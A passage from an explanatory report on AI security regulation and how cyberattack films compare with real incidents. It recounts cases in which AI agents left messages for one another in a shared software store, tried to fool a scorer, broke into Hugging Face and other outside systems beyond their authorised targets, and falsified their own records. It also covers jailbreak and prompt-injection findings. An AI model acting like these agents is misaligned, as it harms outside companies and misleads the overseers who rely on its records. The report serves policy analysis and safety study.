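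The FTC can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. That power suits a case where a company told its customers a model was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. It suits the break-in less well, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's experiment and no customer bought anything on a false promise. The agency could argue that the incident showed that OpenAI's conduct did not match its advertising, so the marketing material the agency requested may matter as much as the incident reports.

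### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the compact's central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham fears that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human direction.

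The proposal has four parts. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and it should stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

The parts on reporting and outside checks could work with existing methods, though governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. The control principle is harder to put into practice because governments would be promising something engineers cannot yet guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI, which advised Burnham, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has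 reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. AISI is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Even if every member signs the compact, it will not be legally enforceable, because G20 agreements are political promises.

Burnham's domestic plans concern a more ordinary threat. He made the proposal shortly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled. His government intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that tightens the rules for services such as health, energy and water. The bill would extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not cover government services, including the Department for Work and Pensions. According to the Prime Minister's Office, ministers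 will add an amendment that commits them to review this exclusion. They also plan to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

### Harms that nobody has to prevent

The rules match the measured harms poorly. The table below compares some findings on these harms with the most specific duty to prevent each harm.

| Harm | What researchers have found | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked office agent | Adaptive attacks beat most of twelve defences over 90% of the time (Nasr and colleagues) | Makers of high-risk systems only, from December 2027 |
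| Stolen AI access | Google's analysts describe a thriving black market in keys | Nobody in particular |
| Criminal use of open-weight models | Simple tricks beat GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts (Fasano and colleagues) | The developer, if it offers a systemic-risk model in the EU |
| Agents that hack without orders | OpenAI lost control more than 80 times, according to California | The largest developers, mainly for catastrophic harm |
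| Theft of a leading model's weights | One or two known leaks by 2024 (RAND) | Developers, under Article 55 and SB 53 |

Responsibility for preventing the theft of model weights is assigned more clearly than for any other threat, even though weight theft has the fewest known cases. This priority may be justified because nobody can recall a stolen model, but ordinary users get much less protection.

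If a hostile email makes Calder's agent send out Calder's bank statements, the model's developer could blame the firm that connected the model to the mailbox. That firm could blame Calder for granting access to the statements, and Calder could reply that it bought a product advertised for this job. If the stolen files contain personal data, European and British data protection law required Calder to keep them secure. The clearest legal responsibility can therefore fall on the victim, even though it is the party least able to fix the model.

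The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will help a little. From December 2027, it will require makers of many software products to design them securely and handle flaws properly. But it generally doesn't cover services that run only on the provider's own computers, as many AI agents do.

The gap is even clearer for stolen keys. A law could require developers to offer spending limits and alert customers to unusual use, as banks do with payment cards, but none of these AI laws explicitly does so. Article 55 binds a Chinese developer that offers a powerful open-weight model in the EU, but a fine would not remove the copies that criminals have already downloaded.

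### The case for preparing early

One good reason for lawmakers to address catastrophes before they have dealt with prompt injection and stolen keys is that laws take years to apply. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first makers of high-risk systems will have to comply with Article 15 in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. If lawmakers wait for a disaster before they start, developers will release several generations of models before the rules apply.

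Biden's definition is another point in favour. It covered models that evade human oversight, which looked far-fetched in 2023, but within three years OpenAI was describing agents that could switch off monitoring. If the government had kept collecting reports under the order, it would have had a better chance of noticing the change before Hugging Face did. It might still have learned nothing useful, since companies can fill in forms without finding their own mistakes.

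Unlikely disasters can also justify modest spending. Under Laplace's rule, the record of failed predictions that sceptics cite gave a chance of catastrophe of about 3% a year. If a catastrophe cost $100 billion, ten times as much as NotPetya, the expected loss would be $3 billion a year, and a rule that prevented one catastrophe in twenty would be worth $150 million a year. If the chance were 0.03%, the rule would be worth only $1.5 million a year. Nobody knows the real odds, so this argument supports cheap precautions much better than expensive ones.

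A developer also has too little reason to pay for those precautions itself, because strangers bear most of the damage when an agent escapes. Bonta makes this argument in his suit. It applies to a small break-in as well as a national blackout, so it would justify duties on developers even if the worst forecasts are wrong.

The main objection to writing laws around an imagined disaster is that they may address the wrong threat. Congress made this mistake in the 1980s, when it concentrated on outside intruders after experts had warned that employees were the bigger danger. SB 53 has a similar weakness because its thresholds may leave a long series of smaller incidents unreported until one is large enough to count. Lowering the reporting threshold, while keeping the heavier duties for catastrophic risks, would require some extra paperwork from companies but would inform regulators of the near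 misses they need to know about to judge whether a catastrophe is likely.

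## How the films compare with what happened

Lawmakers preparing for a disaster that has not happened have to imagine it, and film-makers have already done much of the imagining. Dunn Cavelty and Holloway (2018), who studied cyberthreats in films and television, argue that imagination shapes how people understand threats more than calculation does. The films were more accurate than their critics allowed about the speed of attacks and about machines that hack without human help. They are still a poor guide to what most attackers want and how victims find out they have been attacked.

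### Seven films and the record

In *Hackers* (1995), New York teenagers discover that a company's security chief is stealing from it and has prepared a virus that will capsize its oil tankers. In *The Net* (1995), a software analyst finds a hidden way into widely used security software, and the criminals behind it alter official records so that she loses her home and identity. The villain of *Live Free or Die Hard* (2007) shuts down America's transport, then its finance and communications, then its power. *Leave the World Behind* (2023) follows two families on Long Island as phones, ships and planes fail.

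Machines are the villains of the other three films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war because it sees humanity as a threat. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the film Biden watched, the villain is the Entity, which can falsify almost any digital information. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another.

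| Feature | In the films | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hackers get in after a few minutes of typing | Minutes for some steps, hours or days for a whole attack |
| Lone genius | One brilliant person or one machine | Gangs, spies, people of modest skill, and large groups of AI agents |
| Visible destruction | Sinking ships, crashing planes, blackouts | Mostly fraud, theft and extortion, with occasional outages |
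| Control from one keyboard | One team runs traffic, banks and power | Separate systems, many of which share software and suppliers |
| A machine with its own aims | Skynet protects itself and the Entity seeks power | Agents broke rules to do well in a test |

*Hackers* has ridiculous visuals, but some of its hacks are "pretty realistic", according to Purdue cyberTAP's *Hackers, a '90s Cautionary Tale* (2024). *Thriller, horror, hacker, spy*, a thesis on hacker films, finds that film hackers have become faster and more mobile since the 1970s. Real attacks have moved closer to the speed of those in films. In 2026, intruders at an internet provider had control of three more servers 13 minutes after their first recorded command.

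Most films leave out the preparation that hacking requires. Hack_Curio's *Hacker Depictions* praises *WarGames* for showing its hero researching the people who designed a system before he guesses the password, a step later films often skip. Even the AI models that took over AISI's hardest test network unaided typically needed at least 15 hours, much of which would be dull to watch.

The lone teenage genius is less common in films than people remember. Damian Gordon, a computer science lecturer in Dublin, studied 50 films made over five decades and found that most of their hackers were over 30, worked in IT and were on the right side, according to ITBusiness.ca's *What Hollywood tells you about hackers*. Lillington, in *Reeling in the hackers*, reports that Gordon considered the popular portrayal quite accurate. But his study stopped at 2008, and viewers can't learn much about how break-ins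 work from a character's age and job. *From outcast to hero and back* (Dillon, 2026) follows the hacker through films and games since the 1980s, including Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, whose gifts are practically magical. The hacker who used commercial chatbots to break into nine Mexican agencies is a better guide to 2026, because AI supplied some of the skill.

The films mislead most when they show visible destruction. The security company TrustedSec argues in *Mythos, memory loss, and the part infosec keeps missing* that ransomware, extortion, phishing and stolen passwords are still the bigger problem for most organisations. That is a company's judgement rather than a count, but it fits the cases described earlier. The subscribers whose addresses the intruders read at the internet provider would have noticed nothing, and a theft like that gives a film-maker little to show. Extortionists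 do announce themselves, but usually only after they have copied or locked the files.

The films' plots are often more accurate than their visuals. The security chief in *Hackers* wants the sinking tankers to distract people from his fraud, and the villain of *Live Free or Die Hard* shuts down the country so that he can steal its financial data. Both are after money, as most real intruders are. Both also know the systems from the inside, a threat that experts repeatedly described to Congress in the 1980s. The Entity's most realistic trick is a small one, imitating a colleague's voice to send the hero the wrong way. The AI crimes reported in 2023, the year the film opened, were much the same.

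Nobody has come close to running a country's traffic, banks and power from one room. *The Net* is more plausible because its criminals reach many organisations through one security product they all installed. Real attackers can do something similar through a widely used program or a shared supplier, but they still have to work out what to do inside each organisation.

### The break-in behind "Skynet Day"

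The comparison with *The Terminator* became popular in July 2026. In their Associated Press story *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) describe "Skynet Day" as shorthand for 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents did nothing notable on 22 July, and Hugging Face had shut them out nine days earlier. Kellman and Bahr add that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Simon Willison was less cautious, titling his account of the break-in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

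The best account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to turn a particular software flaw into a working exploit and retrieve hidden text as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages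 and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden text without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine their records and fail them for cheating. They therefore began a large joint effort to fool the scorer, which led them to attack another company. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have handed in the text and received full marks.

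They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. About 19 hours later, the same agent got one of the company's servers to release private data, and 11 hours after that, another agent could run its own programs there. Roughly 700 agents joined in. A large share of them stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

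OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July, and attributed it to an AI system acting "end to end" (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). The public learned five days later that the agents were OpenAI's.

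None of the seven films has a villain quite like the many separate agents in the Hugging Face attack. One of the investigators had expected to find a single agent behind everything, and described the many in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Some agents managed others. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then assigned work to many others. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy".

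The agents' aims were also unlike Skynet's. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding a solution or another agent's record of a similar task, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60. Early reports that the agents simply wanted to steal the answers were therefore incomplete. The counts are rough, because Wijk and colleagues had to use AI to read the enormous records and had no time to check these classifications closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

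Skynet attacks people to preserve itself, whereas some of OpenAI's agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to get information for the other agents. That is poor evidence of a machine trying to survive. Bruce Schneier's comparison of AIs to genies, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), fits better, although a genie in the old stories usually follows the exact wording of a wish. OpenAI's agents ignored instructions to use only the flaw they were given, in pursuit of a good score.

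More worryingly, the agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One reasoned that the user had authorised attacks only on the test's own server. Another called the attack malicious and stayed out, but over 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed an interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the investigation, says that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to trick the scorer. Falsified records would still mislead a security team that relied on them, whatever the agents' motive.

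### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found a fourth in August. An outside company had built all the tests involved. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In each incident, Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time.

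| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records at a company whose name resembled the fictional target's | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target |
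| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon the task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

In July Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too generous. Its researchers now said the models had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and had been reckless, willing to keep going even when this could cause harm.

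This view rests partly on reruns of Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with the evidence altered. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model wrote that it might do harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model also seems to deserve less credit for stopping, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate could be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

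### Faulty tests or reckless models

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published by Lawfare in November, Thallam (2026) rejects the idea that these models outsmarted their keepers. Thallam blames faulty test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, had made a similar case in July. She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the Hugging Face break-in "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She complains that OpenAI's account of the incident was also an advertisement for its models, and fears that talk of rogue machines leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large developers build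 the means to shut their systems down. A switch would have been of little use to OpenAI before it knew that anything was wrong. But the bill would also require incident reports, which Klonick supports.

The records support much of this criticism. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. OpenAI had a warning on 26 June, when an agent gained administrator access to the same internal software store, where agents were already leaving each other messages. After an outage on 4 July, the company investigated, wiped the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages through it again the next day.

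Thallam's description fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Claude was already connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had to use a previously unknown flaw to get out. It is fair to call that test badly built, but it was inadequate partly because of the agents' skill.

Others put more weight on the models' behaviour. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that people had long expected something like this and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* objected to commentators who dismissed the break-in. The most useful evidence for this view comes from a separate AISI test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

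Both explanations can be true, because a break-in of this kind requires both an inadequate barrier and a model that will go past it. Suppose a company accidentally connects 100 of its tests to the internet. If its model does serious harm in 80% of those, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's simulation, there will be 80 incidents. A model that does so 30% of the time would cause 30. Reducing the accidental connections to ten would leave eight incidents with the first model and three with the second. The number of connections is invented, but in this example better isolation prevents more incidents than a better model does, and engineers already know how to isolate tests.

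Isolation doesn't help customers whose agents need to be connected. Calder Freight's agent has to read email and use the booking system, so Calder depends much more on how the model behaves. Anthropic thinks these faults are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its public models would add protection. That is plausible, but Anthropic's testing before release also hadn't revealed how serious the faults were.

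Thallam's proposal is sensible whichever explanation a reader prefers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. Anthropic's experience suggests that one prompt report would not be enough. The company changed its explanation after about six weeks, so a regulator who closed the case in July would have recorded a configuration mistake and missed the models' recklessness.

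### Whether films change what people believe

There is little evidence about how such films affect audiences. *Replication*, a study of 23 people with technical backgrounds, found that they took their ideas about security from films and news as well as from work and education. They could pick out unrealistic hacking in film clips, but most could explain only in simple terms what was wrong. The study followed earlier research that found fiction strongly influences the ideas of people without technical training.

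These studies can show where people get their ideas, but not whether a film makes anyone choose better passwords or support a different law. To test that, researchers would need to compare people who watched *Leave the World Behind* with similar people who watched something else, and question both groups again some months later. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find. Researchers would also now struggle to separate the films' influence from that of the news.

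The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal, such as the stories about Reagan and Biden. Officials certainly borrow the films' vocabulary. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might be able to make life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them. He took a familiar name for this worry from the film, but he could easily have had the worry without it.
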